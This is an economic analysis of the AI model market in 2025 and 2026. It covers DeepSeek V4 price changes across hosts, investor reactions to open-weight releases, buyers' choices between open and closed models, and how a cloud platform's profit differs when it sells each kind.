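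| Blended price per million tokens | V4 Flash | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek before 16 August | $0.06 | $0.18 |
| DeepSeek after, off-peak | $0.11 | $0.35 |
| DeepSeek after, peak | $0.23 | $0.69 |
| Low-priced endpoints on OpenRouter | $0.04 to $0.07 (late August) | $0.13, then $0.33 to $0.38 (late November) |

Other hosts undercut DeepSeek on V4 Flash. About a week after DeepSeek raised its price, four of the endpoints on OpenRouter offered the model at roughly the old price. A customer willing to change host could avoid the increase.

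The answer for V4 Pro, the larger model, is less clear. In late November OpenRouter's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* listed 21 endpoints, including DeepSeek's own. Only one charged less than DeepSeek's old price, and it was offering an 81% discount. Four others were close to DeepSeek's off-peak rate, which is about half its peak rate. Seven charged exactly $3.96 per million output tokens, the same as DeepSeek at peak. Doubleword, for example, charges $0.09 per million input tokens and $0.18 per million output tokens on V4 Flash, but $1.32 and $3.96 on V4 Pro.

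This is probably because DeepSeek had been selling V4 Pro for less than other hosts could. In June, TokenMonopoly's *Best value DeepSeek V4 Pro API providers*, a small price tracker, compared the price of 150 million input and 30 million output tokens at 15 hosts. DeepSeek charged $91, and the others charged between $160 and $833. At DeepSeek's new prices, the same tokens would cost $158 off-peak and $317 at peak, and the peak price is in the middle of the other hosts' range. The peak price was also close to what DeepSeek had listed in April before the discount.

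Scarce capacity helps explain why hosts did not cut prices further. DeepSeek's peak hours coincide with the Chinese working day, and DeepSeek limits each account to 500 simultaneous requests for V4 Pro. When APIYI reaches that limit, it sends requests to BytePlus or Alibaba Cloud, which cost it more than DeepSeek does, so APIYI now charges the peak rate all day. Some hosts later raised their prices too. Calloway (2026) reports in *Alibaba quietly tripled DeepSeek prices* that Alibaba raised its output price for V4 Flash from $0.40 to $1.32 in October, matching DeepSeek's peak rate.

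The episode suggests that publishing a model's weights keeps its price from rising above the lowest price the next host can afford to charge, but only while that host has room for more customers. Open weights limit the prices of closed models in the same way. If hosts are full or raise their prices, the open-weight alternative becomes more expensive and closed developers can charge more. During peak hours in late August, DeepSeek's own V4 Flash service cost more per token than Luna, a closed model.

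### How stock markets reacted to R1 and K3

Investors' reactions also indicate which companies lose when a strong open-weight model appears. Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, compared share prices around the releases of R1 and K3. He chose a window for each release from market commentary and measured the change between the closing prices on its first and last days. The R1 window was 24 to 27 January 2025, several days after the release, and the K3 window was 15 to 17 July 2026.

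| | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq 100 index | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (Google's owner) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | no data | −17.1% |
| Zhipu | no data | −35.1% |
| OpenAI (pre-IPO futures) | no data | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (pre-IPO futures) | no data | −1.8% |

The overall market fell by similar amounts after R1 and K3, but different companies lost the most. Taboga reads R1 as news about costs. If a company could train and run a strong model so cheaply, the industry might need fewer chips, so Nvidia's shares fell. K3 was priced close to the leading closed models, so he reads it as news that one more company could supply a strong model at the existing price. Zhipu and MiniMax, Chinese developers that mainly sell models, lost the most. Alibaba also trains models, but it has a cloud and many other businesses, and its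 shares barely moved. Taboga concludes that open-weight models shift profits between companies rather than eliminating them.

This evidence is suggestive at best. Taboga did not subtract the change each share would have shown in an ordinary week, as event studies usually do, and he says the figures are not causal estimates. Both windows were during an earnings season, and the second also overlapped with a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. The futures trade on cryptocurrency exchanges, where low trading volume can distort prices. Moonshot had announced K3 by then but not published its weights, so the reaction was partly to a promised release.

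Still, Zhipu's fall is what one would expect from the price ceiling. Its GLM 5.2 was the strongest open-weight model until K3 overtook it. A developer without a lead in quality can charge little extra, whether its weights are open or closed.

### Would prices have fallen anyway?

Prices for a given level of ability have fallen quickly. Mozilla finds that the price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell about 60-fold over 45 months, or roughly threefold each year. Much of this decline would have happened without open weights, because newer chips and better software keep cutting the cost of serving models.

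Closed developers also undercut each other. In July 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, charged $2 for input and $6 for output on Grok 4.5, a closed model, well below K3's price. Running Artificial Analysis' tests cost $640 on Grok 4.5 and $712 on the open-weight GLM 5.2. A buyer looking for a good, cheap model could therefore have chosen a closed one, and its price may have limited what other closed developers could charge that buyer.

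A seller does not have to lower its price when its costs fall. Anthropic spends only a small part of its revenue on serving customers, so the price it can charge depends far more on their alternatives than on the cost of serving them. Closed rivals can provide an alternative, but there are few of them, and any of them can change its price at will.

V4 Flash offers a cleaner comparison because every seller had the same model. In late August, other hosts sold it for well under half of what DeepSeek charged at peak. Better hardware and rivalry among closed developers cannot explain the difference, since DeepSeek could buy similar chips and faced the same closed rivals. Without published weights, customers would have had to pay DeepSeek's new price or change models. This evidence covers only one small model over a few weeks, and some hosts may have been selling at a loss.

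The effect is much harder to see at the top of the market. Anthropic charged $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5 while Moonshot charged $15 for K3. Fable 5 outscored K3 on most tests and cost more than twice as much to run on the full set.

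## Which models buyers choose, by volume and by spending

Many companies buy both open-weight and closed models. Open-weight models handle a large and growing share of the tokens but receive a small share of the spending. Buyers may be missing a chance to save money, or they may be paying extra only for work that needs a better model.

### OpenRouter in 2025

Nagle and Yue searched OpenRouter's data for models that were good value but little used. From May to September 2025 they recorded how many tokens each model processed each day, which hosts offered it and what those hosts charged. When hosts charged different prices for the same model, Nagle and Yue used the lowest. They combined this data with scores from three tests, of graduate-level science (GPQA), general knowledge and programming puzzles, and with ratings from LM Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers.

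Closed models handled about 80% of the tokens and earned about 96% of the revenue. Taboga cites average prices, weighted by use, of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones. Nagle and Yue attribute most of the price gap to competition between hosts. Sixteen hosts offered DeepSeek V3, while the five outlets for Claude Sonnet 4 all charged the same price. Anthropic earned far more than any other developer. In the week of 14 September, its models took in $2.70 million through OpenRouter, compared with $76,000 for those of DeepSeek, the most successful open developer.

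To see how much of this price and quality could explain, Nagle and Yue fitted an equation to between 82 and 264 models in July 2025:

log(tokens) = a × log(price) + b × (test scores) + c × (open or closed)

The value of c was between −1.0 and −2.1, so an open model handled 63 to 88% fewer tokens than a closed one with the same price and test scores. This is only a correlation, and the equation omits a developer's reputation and how well a model works with popular coding tools, both of which could favour closed models. The difference was also no longer statistically significant when Nagle and Yue let test scores count differently for open and closed models.

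Still, some individual choices are hard to explain. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 handled far more tokens than Alibaba's Qwen 235B, even though Qwen scored higher on science (75% against 67%) and programming (52% against 46%) and cost $0.18 per million input tokens against $2.00.

### How Nagle and Yue reach $24.8 billion

Their estimate of what buyers could have saved starts with a simulation. For each week of summer 2025 and each closed model, they looked for an open model that scored higher on a given test and cost less. They found one for 92% of the closed models, which handled 79% of closed tokens. They then moved all of those tokens to the open replacements. Depending on the test and on how they picked the replacement, spending fell by between 57% and 80%, with a median of 70.6%. Applying the median to the whole market gives the headline figure:

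forgone savings = 70.6% × $35.1 billion = $24.8 billion

The market size is the less reliable of the two numbers. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimated that companies spent $3.5 billion on access to models in 2024 and $8.4 billion in the first half of 2025. Nagle and Yue fitted an exponential curve to those two points, which implies that spending grows tenfold every year, and got $26.7 billion for the second half of 2025. A straight line through the same points gives a 2025 market of $21.2 billion and reduces the forgone savings to $15 billion.

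Menlo's later figures also suggest that the exponential curve was too steep. Its 2026 report put enterprise AI spending a year earlier at $33 billion, about half of it on Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026). The two reports may not cover the same buyers, but $35.1 billion for model access alone looks too high. If the market was nearer $16.5 billion, the same method gives about $12 billion. However, Nagle and Yue also sized the market in two other ways and got larger figures, $42.7 billion from Google's token counts and $60.4 billion from OpenAI's revenue. They describe all three as order-of-magnitude estimates.

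The 70.6% figure also has weaknesses. A replacement model had to win on only one public test at a time, and open models do worse on private tests than on public ones. None of the four measures covered long programming jobs in an existing codebase. Nagle and Yue multiplied tokens by list prices, which ignores discounts for cached input and the extra tokens that some open models use for the same job. The simulation also holds prices constant while most of the market changes supplier, although hosts would have needed far more chips to handle that work.

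Nagle and Yue acknowledge that buyers could have achieved part of the saving by switching to a newer, cheaper closed model.

OpenRouter's customers chose a service built for trying different models, so the rest of the market probably used open models even less. Nagle and Yue therefore regard their result as conservative. But OpenRouter handled only about 0.3 to 1% of the market, and nobody knows whether its customers used models for similar tasks to everyone else's.

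They also estimated that open models were already saving users between $350 million and $1.23 billion across the market. Total spending would have been 1.0 to 3.5% higher if those users had had to use the cheapest closed model with equal or better scores. The estimate leaves out whatever closed developers would have added to their prices without open competitors.

### What changed in 2026

Open-weight models' share of tokens rose steeply in 2026. Total traffic on OpenRouter grew from about 10 trillion tokens a week in late February to 210 trillion in the week of 2 November. Chinese models handled 55% of that November traffic and had led American ones for 28 weeks in a row, according to 凤凰网's *狂降95%成本！美国大厂疯狂“白嫖”中国AI，背后真相却让人心酸* (2026). DeepSeek V4.1 Flash alone handled 53 trillion tokens, a quarter of the total. The Chinese share is only a rough guide to the open-weight share, because some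 Chinese models are closed and some American ones are open.

The most popular models on OpenRouter are cheap. In mid-September, eight of the top ten models in OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) came from Tencent, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Xiaomi and Nvidia, which mainly publish weights, and none came from Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, a closed model, ranked first, six weeks after OpenAI cut its price by 80%.

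Open-weight models account for a much smaller share of spending than of volume. This is clearest in data from Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications. Its AI Gateway, like OpenRouter, passes requests to many models. Models from open-weight developers processed 11% of the gateway's tokens in April and 29% in June, but their share of spending stayed below 4%, according to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026). In July they reached 36% of tokens and 8.6% of spending, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). Anthropic's models accounted for 30% of tokens and 65% of spending that month.

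DeepSeek accounted for a quarter of the gateway's tokens in July, up from less than 1% in April, but its share of spending barely moved. More than 90% of the growth in open-weight spending came from Moonshot and Z.ai, whose newest models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, cost over eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's. Buyers will evidently pay more for an open-weight model if it is good enough. K3 is an imperfect example, because Moonshot did not publish its weights until the end of July and so was the only seller for most of the month, like the developer of a closed model.

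The open-weight share of tokens reached a record 62% on 22 August and averaged about half over two months, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026).

Vercel's method probably understates open-weight use and misstates spending. Its monthly shares count only four developers that serve their own models (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai), so they leave out Qwen, Google's Gemma and OpenAI's open models. Vercel also values every request at the developer's list price, which ignores negotiated discounts.

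A few heavy users seem to account for much of the open-weight volume. Vercel's *AI model leaderboards* (2026) rank models by the share of teams that use them, and from mid-August to mid-November nine of the top ten came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was used by 15.8% of teams. Models from a popular family with many versions can rank lower because the family's users are split among them, but a model that handles a quarter of all tokens would appear near the top if most teams were using it.

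### Surveys and payment records

Most AI spending never passes through a router. Router data excludes direct purchases from Anthropic or OpenAI, purchases under cloud contracts, and subscriptions such as ChatGPT, all of which are mostly for closed models. It also excludes companies that run open-weight models on their own servers. AI agents account for 80% of OpenRouter's tokens, so its rankings mainly reflect which models people choose for agents.

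Menlo's 2026 survey covers more of the market. Between 8 and 26 September, Morning Consult polled 400 people who make AI decisions at American companies and together control more than $4 billion of AI spending. 财联社's *Anthropic投资人：美国企业的开源支出账单近9成流向中国公司* (2026) reports that open models had 19% of tokens but only 4% of spending on models. Their average price was $0.13 per million tokens, against $0.70 for closed models. These figures are consistent, since 19% of tokens at $0.13 and 81% at $0.70 gives open models just over 4% of spending.

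| | Period | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending | Closed price as a multiple of open price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagle and Yue (OpenRouter) | May to September 2025 | 21% | 4% | 6 |
| Vercel | June 2026 | 29% | under 4% | about 10 |
| Vercel | July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% | 6 |
| Menlo Ventures survey | September 2026 | 19% | 4% | 5 |

The last column for Vercel is each group's share of spending divided by its share of tokens. This ratio reflects differences in the jobs as well as the models, so it does not measure the premium on any one job.

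Menlo found that 89% of American companies' spending on open models was on Chinese models, including 61% on Kimi and 15% on DeepSeek. Llama, the leading Western family, accounted for 7%. A company that runs Kimi through an American host pays the host, though news reports often describe this spending as money flowing to China. Menlo has invested in both Anthropic and OpenRouter, so its interests are mixed.

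Payment records show fewer open-weight buyers than token counts would suggest. Ramp, a corporate spending platform, tracks the share of its customers that pay for services offering many models, and uses it as a stand-in for use of open-weight and Chinese models. Among customers that spend on AI, this share rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July (Fortune, 2026) and 6.4% in August (Ramp, *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, 2026). In August, 43.8% of all businesses on the platform paid Anthropic and 39.8% paid OpenAI.

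Ramp's measure is inflated by closed models, which these services also sell, but it misses open-weight models that companies rent from a large cloud, run themselves or use inside other products. The coding company Cursor, for example, built its own model on a Chinese open-weight one with help from Fireworks, and its customers pay only Cursor.

Companies that use these services spent a median of $248 per employee on AI in June, 23 times as much as the median business that buys AI, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026). Although they know the alternatives, 96.4% of them also paid Anthropic or OpenAI for closed models.

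Large companies show a similar preference. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) surveyed technology chiefs at 100 of the world's 2,000 largest companies for *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* and concluded that "an emerging oligopoly" still leads the market. They work for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, another OpenRouter investor.

### How buyers respond to prices

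Buyers who pay a premium may still respond strongly to a price change. Nagle and Yue estimate that a model priced 10% higher than another with similar scores handled 5 to 10% fewer tokens. But this compares different models. Measuring how buyers respond when one seller raises its price requires prices that change, and most models keep the same price for months.

*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a New York University study, covers 53 models over 27 weeks from August 2025 to February 2026. It groups each developer's models into flagship, balanced and value products, 20 in all. The average price of a product then changes as new models arrive and customers switch between them. The study estimates how customers respond using a statistical model. The model allows for closer competition among open products, and among closed products, than between the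 two groups.

Lisk estimates that a 10% price increase reduces a product's use by about 7.8%. It raises the use of each rival in the same group (open or closed) by about 1.3%, and of each rival in the other group by less than 0.1%. Substitution is about 15 times stronger within each group than between them, with a 95% confidence interval of 10 to 49.

Lisk has to assume how much AI use happens outside OpenRouter, and the ratio is less sensitive to this assumption than the 7.8% is. The baseline assumes that outside use equals use inside. If outside use is half as large, the price response rises to 11% and the ratio hardly changes. If it is twice as large, the estimates stop making sense. Part of each product's measured price change also comes from customers moving to its cheaper models.

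Lisk's study does not settle whether openness itself explains the divide. Lisk takes the line between open and closed models as given, and most open models are cheap, so the result could partly reflect competition between models with similar prices.

Google's share of Vercel's tokens fell from 24% in June 2026 to 11% in July, and most of what it lost went to DeepSeek, particularly in personal-assistant apps. Google's models are closed and DeepSeek's are open, so buyers do switch from closed to open models when both are cheap and the work is routine. Luna's first place on OpenRouter after its price cut suggests that they will also switch from open models to closed ones.

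Buyers also switch from expensive closed models to cheaper closed ones. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* that the average price Ramp's customers paid fell 41%, from $1.15 per million tokens in March to $0.68 in September. The most advanced models' share of tokens fell from 53% in early August to 45%. Many companies had made mid-range models such as Terra and Sonnet the default for their staff, and Ramp does not think open-weight models drove the decline.

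Lisk also cites a broader 2025 study by Demirer, Fradkin and two co-authors, which found large price declines alongside lasting differences between models. Fradkin had earlier used OpenRouter data to study competition among the leading closed models. According to Lisk, the broader study's evidence does not support treating AI models as interchangeable.

### Why buyers pay more

Nagle and Yue list ten possible reasons for choosing a more expensive closed model, from legal recourse against the seller to habit, but their data cannot distinguish among them. The 2026 figures allow rough tests of a few.

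**Quality on hard tasks** is the best-supported explanation. Anthropic's share of Vercel spending is highest where mistakes are expensive. In coding agents, it received more than 80% of July's spending, while DeepSeek handled nearly a third of the tokens. Even within a single field, buyers seem to send routine steps to a cheap model and difficult ones to Claude. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase did much the same when it made GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.7 the default models for its engineers and moved tasks such as code review and document summaries off the leading closed models. It cut its AI spending by nearly half while its token use kept growing.

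Switching costs matter less on a gateway, where changing models takes one line of code. Three in four of Vercel's larger teams changed at least a tenth of their model mix in July, and Anthropic still received 65% of spending. Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most expensive model, went on sale on 9 June, and a US export-control order took it off the market from 12 June until the end of the month. When it came back, use returned to its earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using it were new, so habit cannot explain why they chose it.

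Companies that buy directly from a developer face higher switching costs. Lindy, the start-up that moved from Claude to DeepSeek, reported that its costs fell by about 95%, its success rate held steady and replies became slightly slower. Companies whose switch failed are less likely to announce it, so this one case is weak evidence of the average result.

Compliance and trust are harder to test. A bank may refuse a Chinese model even if it runs on an American server, and until recently the strongest open-weight models were nearly all Chinese. Menlo conducted its survey before Meta released Muse Spark Open and Amazon released Ergo. If worries about Chinese models held buyers back, these American releases should raise open-weight models' share of spending. If that share stays near 4%, quality or habit is the more likely explanation.

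**Poor information** was one of the explanations Nagle and Yue favoured. They had met organisations that believed an open model would expose their data to competitors. Some buyers do stick with outdated models. In 2025, Nagle and Yue listed Gemini 2.5 Flash among the closed models with better and cheaper open rivals, and it was still the main model for 3.7% of Vercel's teams in autumn 2026. But 81% of July's tokens on Vercel's gateway went to models that had been there for less than six months, so inattention probably affects only a small part of the volume.

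On this evidence, buyers seem to pay the premium for the best closed models on difficult work mostly by choice. Nagle and Yue's argument that buyers underuse cheaper open-weight models is stronger for routine work, much of which has since moved to those models. Open-weight developers' small share of spending partly reflects this shift, because moving a job to a model at a sixth of the price eliminates most of the spending on it. If the open-weight tokens on Vercel's gateway in July had cost as much as the rest, the total bill would have been 43% higher.

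That figure overstates how much open weights saved buyers, since few would have sent such routine work to Claude. Without DeepSeek V4 Flash, many would have chosen OpenAI's closed GPT-5-Nano, which costs about 2.7 times as much per token but only a sixth of the gateway's average price.

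## How a platform's profit differs between open-weight and closed models

A customer who moves routine work from Claude to DeepSeek gets a much smaller bill, and the hosting platform's income changes too. A platform that sells both closed and open-weight models has a reason to promote whichever kind earns it more. A short formula for each kind gives a first estimate of what the platform earns.

closed model: profit per million tokens = platform's share × price + margin on computing sold to the developer

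open-weight model: profit per million tokens = price − fee to the developer − serving cost

In *Anthropic Growth and Bedrock Mix Drive AWS Margins Higher While Peers Lag*, Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction between models that a platform owns or can use freely and models that it distributes for someone else.

### A worked example

Suppose a closed model sells for $10 per million tokens, and the platform keeps 25% and sells computing to the developer at cost. The platform earns $2.50 per million tokens. If an open-weight model sells for $2.50 per million tokens, costs $1.50 to serve and requires no fee to its developer, the platform earns $1.00. It has to sell 2.5 times as many tokens of the open-weight model to make the same profit.

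These are round numbers, and the result is sensitive to them. At the 16% commission that Amazon and Google kept in 2025, the closed model would earn $1.60, and the open model would need only 1.6 times the volume to match it. If instead the open model's licence gave its developer 20% of sales, the host would keep $0.50 and need five times the volume.

Some platforms take a share of the developer's gross profit rather than of the price. Amazon has received about half of Anthropic's gross profit on Claude sales through its cloud, according to a report by The Information summarised in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Set to Pay Cloud Partners $80 Billion Through 2029*. If the closed model in the example needs $3 of computing per million tokens, the gross profit is $7 and the platform's half is $3.50. Under such a deal the platform gains when serving becomes cheaper. If the computing cost fell to $1.50, the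 platform's half would rise to $4.25, while a 25% share of the price would stay at $2.50. A host of an open-weight model keeps such savings only until rival hosts have them too.

The host of an open-weight model also pays for idle servers. Its cost of $1.50 per million tokens is for a $24-an-hour server that is 44% busy. At 30%, the cost rises to $2.22 and the profit shrinks to $0.28, and below about 27% the host loses money. With a closed model, the contract can put much of this risk on the developer. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised to spend at least $269 billion with Microsoft, Google and Amazon by 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. But a cloud selling Claude by the token takes more risk than one renting out chips on a five-year contract, because its income depends on usage, according to Ontiveros and colleagues.

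### When lower prices bring more volume

In the example, the open model costs a quarter as much as the closed one. How much more customers use it depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is a constant e, cutting the price to a quarter multiplies use by 4 to the power e. When e is about 0.66, customers use the open model 2.5 times as much as the closed one, and the platform earns the same profit from each.

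Published estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. Nagle and Yue's figures imply an elasticity between 0.5 and 1, and Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimate a short-run value just above 1. At an elasticity of 0.5, customers use twice as many tokens and the open model earns $2.00, less than the closed one. At 1, they use four times as many and it earns $4.00.

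With an elasticity of 1, customers spend the same amount whatever the price, so the platform only has to compare what it keeps from each dollar. It keeps 40 cents on the open model and 25 cents on the closed one.

The elasticities are an uncertain guide to a platform's profit because they measure how customers choose between models. Much of the extra volume on a cheap model comes from other models, some of which the same platform sells. The platform loses $1.50 per million tokens when a customer moves a fixed job from its closed model to its open one, but gains $1.00 per million when the customer brings the job from a rival platform. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) finds that some new models on OpenRouter bring in new use, while others mainly take it from existing models.

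Total use may also respond to price more than the averages suggest. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, finds that overall demand is not very sensitive to price. But when some models became very cheap and fast, people gave them longer texts, made more repeated attempts and used more tokens in total. The study describes hobbyists and software development pipelines as very sensitive to cost, and companies with critical tasks as willing to pay high prices. A platform whose customers are mostly banks would therefore probably gain less volume from a cheap model.

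The price gap may be wider than in the example. Demirer and colleagues find that open models cost about 90% less than closed models of the same ability. If the open model sold for $1.00 and the host still kept 40%, it would earn $0.40 and need 6.25 times the volume to match its earnings on the closed model.

A platform that relies on commissions can also lose revenue when a model's developer cuts prices. Anthropic estimated that lower prices reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. The cloud platforms' commissions on their share of those sales would have fallen in proportion.

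### Profit per chip-hour when chips are scarce

Profit per million tokens is the right measure only if the platform has servers to spare. When every server is busy, selling more of one model means selling less of another, and the platform should compare what an hour of the same machine earns:

profit per server-hour = profit per million tokens × millions of tokens the server produces in an hour

At a computing cost of $1.50 per million tokens, a server that costs $24 an hour produces 16 million tokens of the open model in that hour, and the platform earns $16 after paying for the server. The closed model needs twice as much computing per token, so the same server produces 8 million tokens an hour. The developer pays for the server, and the platform earns a $20 commission. The platform therefore earns 25% more per server-hour from the closed model, compared with 2.5 times as much per token.

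The open model earns more instead if the closed model needs so much computing power per token that it produces fewer than 6.4 million tokens an hour. At exactly 6.4 million, the two earn the same. The open model also earns more if the platform keeps 16% of the closed model's revenue instead of 25%, because the commission is then $12.80 an hour. A platform that is short of chips may therefore earn more from a small open-weight model than from a large closed one, even though it earns far less per token.

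Scarcity also raises the rent the server could earn from another customer. If that customer would pay $36 an hour, a host running the open model gives up $12 of profit, so its $16 profit is only $4 more than it would make by renting the machine out. With a closed model, the platform can charge the developer the higher rent and still earn its commission, if the contract allows it. Hosts of open-weight models catch up if their own prices also rise, as DeepSeek's did in August.

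Claude's sales on Bedrock, Amazon's service for selling access to models, fit this account. Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that in early 2026 these sales came to about $26 million a year per megawatt of computing, which would give Bedrock an operating margin of about 55%, well above the margin on rented chips. They also believe Amazon's deal with Anthropic includes targets for sales per unit of computing, so Amazon's margin grows as Claude's customers spend more on the same machines. The figures come from a financial model that SemiAnalysis sells to investors, and Amazon has not published its own.

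### Other products, shares and the platform's own models

A cloud also sells storage, databases and computing, and the model a customer uses can bring in this business. Suppose a customer uses a billion tokens a month, which earns the platform a profit of $2,500 with the closed model and $1,000 with the open one. If the open model also leads the customer to buy $5,000 of other services at a 30% margin, the extra $1,500 in profit closes the gap. This could happen when a company adapts an open model to its own data, because it then keeps the data in the cloud and rents chips for the training. It could just as easily happen with a closed model, if the customer came to the cloud to get that model. An independent host has much less to sell besides tokens, so it has to make its profit on them.

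Google Cloud has used sales of one product to win sales of others. Ontiveros and colleagues describe how Meta first rented GPUs from Google Cloud, then adopted Gemini on a large scale, and then agreed to a very large deal for Google's own chips.

Many large customers have also committed in advance to spending a certain amount with their cloud. According to Sacra's *Cloud Providers Subsidize AI Inference*, Microsoft lets them pay for AI services from prepaid Azure credit, and Google lets some model use draw on discounts for committed spending. Model use then feels cheap to the customer but brings the cloud little new money. If the customer will spend the same $1 million either way, the cloud in the example keeps $400,000 by selling the open model and $250,000 by selling the closed one.

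Amazon and Google own part of Anthropic. Zinner reports that their agreements cap Amazon's stake at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, although each company can waive its cap. A 12% shareholder has a claim on 12% of what the developer earns on each sale. In the example, the developer has $4.50 left after paying for the commission and computing, so a 12% stake adds $0.54 to the platform's $2.50.

The effect on the value of the shares can be much larger. Sacra puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at $80 billion and its value at $1.5 trillion, about 19 times as much. If that ratio held for new sales, a customer who spent an extra $10 a year on Claude would add about $190 to Anthropic's value, of which some $22 would belong to a 12% shareholder. The ratio surely does not hold for every dollar, and Amazon could not sell its stake quickly at that price. But gains on the stake do appear in Amazon's accounts.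 Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon booked $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026, including $12.3 billion from revaluing its holding. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amazon booked more income from the stake in a single quarter than it earned from advertising.

Because Amazon owns a stake in Anthropic, it gains from Claude's sales even when they happen through a rival cloud. The stake therefore gives Amazon little extra reason to win a Claude customer from Google, but it does give Amazon a reason not to promote an open model that would replace Claude.

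A cloud platform that sells a closed model it trained itself keeps the whole price, minus the cost of serving the model. In the example that is $7 per million tokens, almost three times the commission on a partner's model. Google is in this position with Gemini, which it sells alongside Claude on the same platform. The $7 leaves out research, which Alphabet records separately from its cloud division. Ontiveros and colleagues note that this research item reached $5.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and that recording it separately makes the cloud division's margin look better than the company's. However, research spending does not rise with each extra token, so a salesperson choosing which model to recommend can ignore it.

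A platform profits less from owning an open-weight model than a closed one, because other hosts can sell the open-weight model too. Alibaba charges customers to run the Qwen models it has released, as *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) points out, but it has no more control over the price than any other host.

Microsoft has something close to ownership of a closed model. It holds a licence to OpenAI's models until 2032, and since April 2026 it no longer pays OpenAI a share of its sales (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*). That share had been 20% (Palazzolo and Weinberg, *The Nuances of Cursor's Gross Margin; Comparing GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos*). Microsoft's profit on these sales is now the price less the serving cost, as it is for open-weight models, but Microsoft charges a closed model's price and has few rival sellers. A platform's profit depends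 on its contract and on the number of competing sellers, and publishing the weights is only one way to change these.

### Cheap models as a complement

A platform may have reasons to promote open models even when it earns less on them. The software entrepreneur Joel Spolsky described one in *Strategy Letter V* (2002), published on Joel on Software. Two products are complements if people usually buy them together, like cars and petrol. When one becomes cheaper, demand for the other rises. A company therefore gains if the price of its product's complements falls to what Spolsky calls the commodity price, the lowest that many sellers of indistinguishable goods can sustain.

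IBM published the specifications of its personal computer so that other firms could make cheap add-in cards for it. Microsoft avoided giving IBM an exclusive licence to its operating system, and later sold the same system to every maker of compatible machines. As computers became cheaper, more people bought them, and each computer needed an operating system.

For a cloud that mainly sells computing, the model is a complement to what it sells. In the example, $10 spent on the closed model pays for $3 of computing, with the rest going to the developer and the platform's commission, while $10 spent on the open model pays for $6 of computing. Rickard, in *Commoditizing Your Complements in the Cloud Era*, sees this as the reverse of the PC era, with hardware sellers now gaining from cheap software.

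MySQL, a free database, replaced Oracle's paid software for much web traffic, and part of the money moved to services that run free databases for a fee, such as Amazon's RDS. Gee (2026), in *The Structural Case for Open-Source AI*, expects the same to happen with AI models. Gee also argues that free software displaces a paid product only when someone takes on the work of running it, which is what a hosting platform does.

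Spolsky's own counter-example is Sun Microsystems, which made its money from hardware but developed Java, a language that let programmers run the same program on any machine. That made Sun's computers easier to replace. Open weights could also make a cloud easier to replace, because a customer can run the identical model at dozens of hosts. A large cloud has some protection, since moving a company's databases, access rules and billing is much harder than moving a model. A smaller host that sells little besides model access has almost no protection, but it has little choice except to offer open models, because the leading closed developers do not let it sell theirs.

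Microsoft has several of these interests at once. In July 2026 it signed an open letter in favour of open weights, with Meta, Nvidia, Mistral and more than 20 other companies. The Decoder's *Microsoft's open-weight AI push is so obviously an Azure play it hurts* argues that Microsoft wants customers to find more models on Azure and have fewer reasons to use rival platforms. Microsoft also pays for the models in its own products, such as GitHub Copilot, where it has begun to replace OpenAI's and Anthropic's models with cheaper ones of its own. The Decoder infers these motives from Microsoft's business. Microsoft's own explanation is that customers should use the right model for each task.

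### A better bargaining position

An open-weight model can also raise a platform's income from closed ones by increasing what the platform would earn without a deal. Each side in a negotiation can insist on at least what it would earn without one, and in a simple theory they split the rest equally.

In the example, the platform and the developer divide $7 per million tokens, the $10 price less $3 of computing. Suppose that without a deal the developer could earn $2 on these customers by selling to them directly or through another cloud, while the platform would earn nothing. The deal adds $5, and each side gets half. The platform's $2.50 is the example's 25% commission on the $10 price.

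Now suppose the platform could instead earn $1.00 by offering the same customers an open model. The closed-model deal then adds only $4, because the platform gives up that $1.00 by signing it. The platform gets $1.00 plus half of the $4, or $3.00. Its commission rises to 30%, which is worth another $50 million a year on $1 billion of closed-model sales, even if the platform never sells any open-model tokens.

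A platform's threat to steer customers to an open model is credible only if they would accept the substitute. If they insist on Claude, they will go to another cloud, and the platform's fallback is worth nothing. Open models are good substitutes for routine work, so the threat is most credible there and least credible for the difficult tasks that account for most of the spending.

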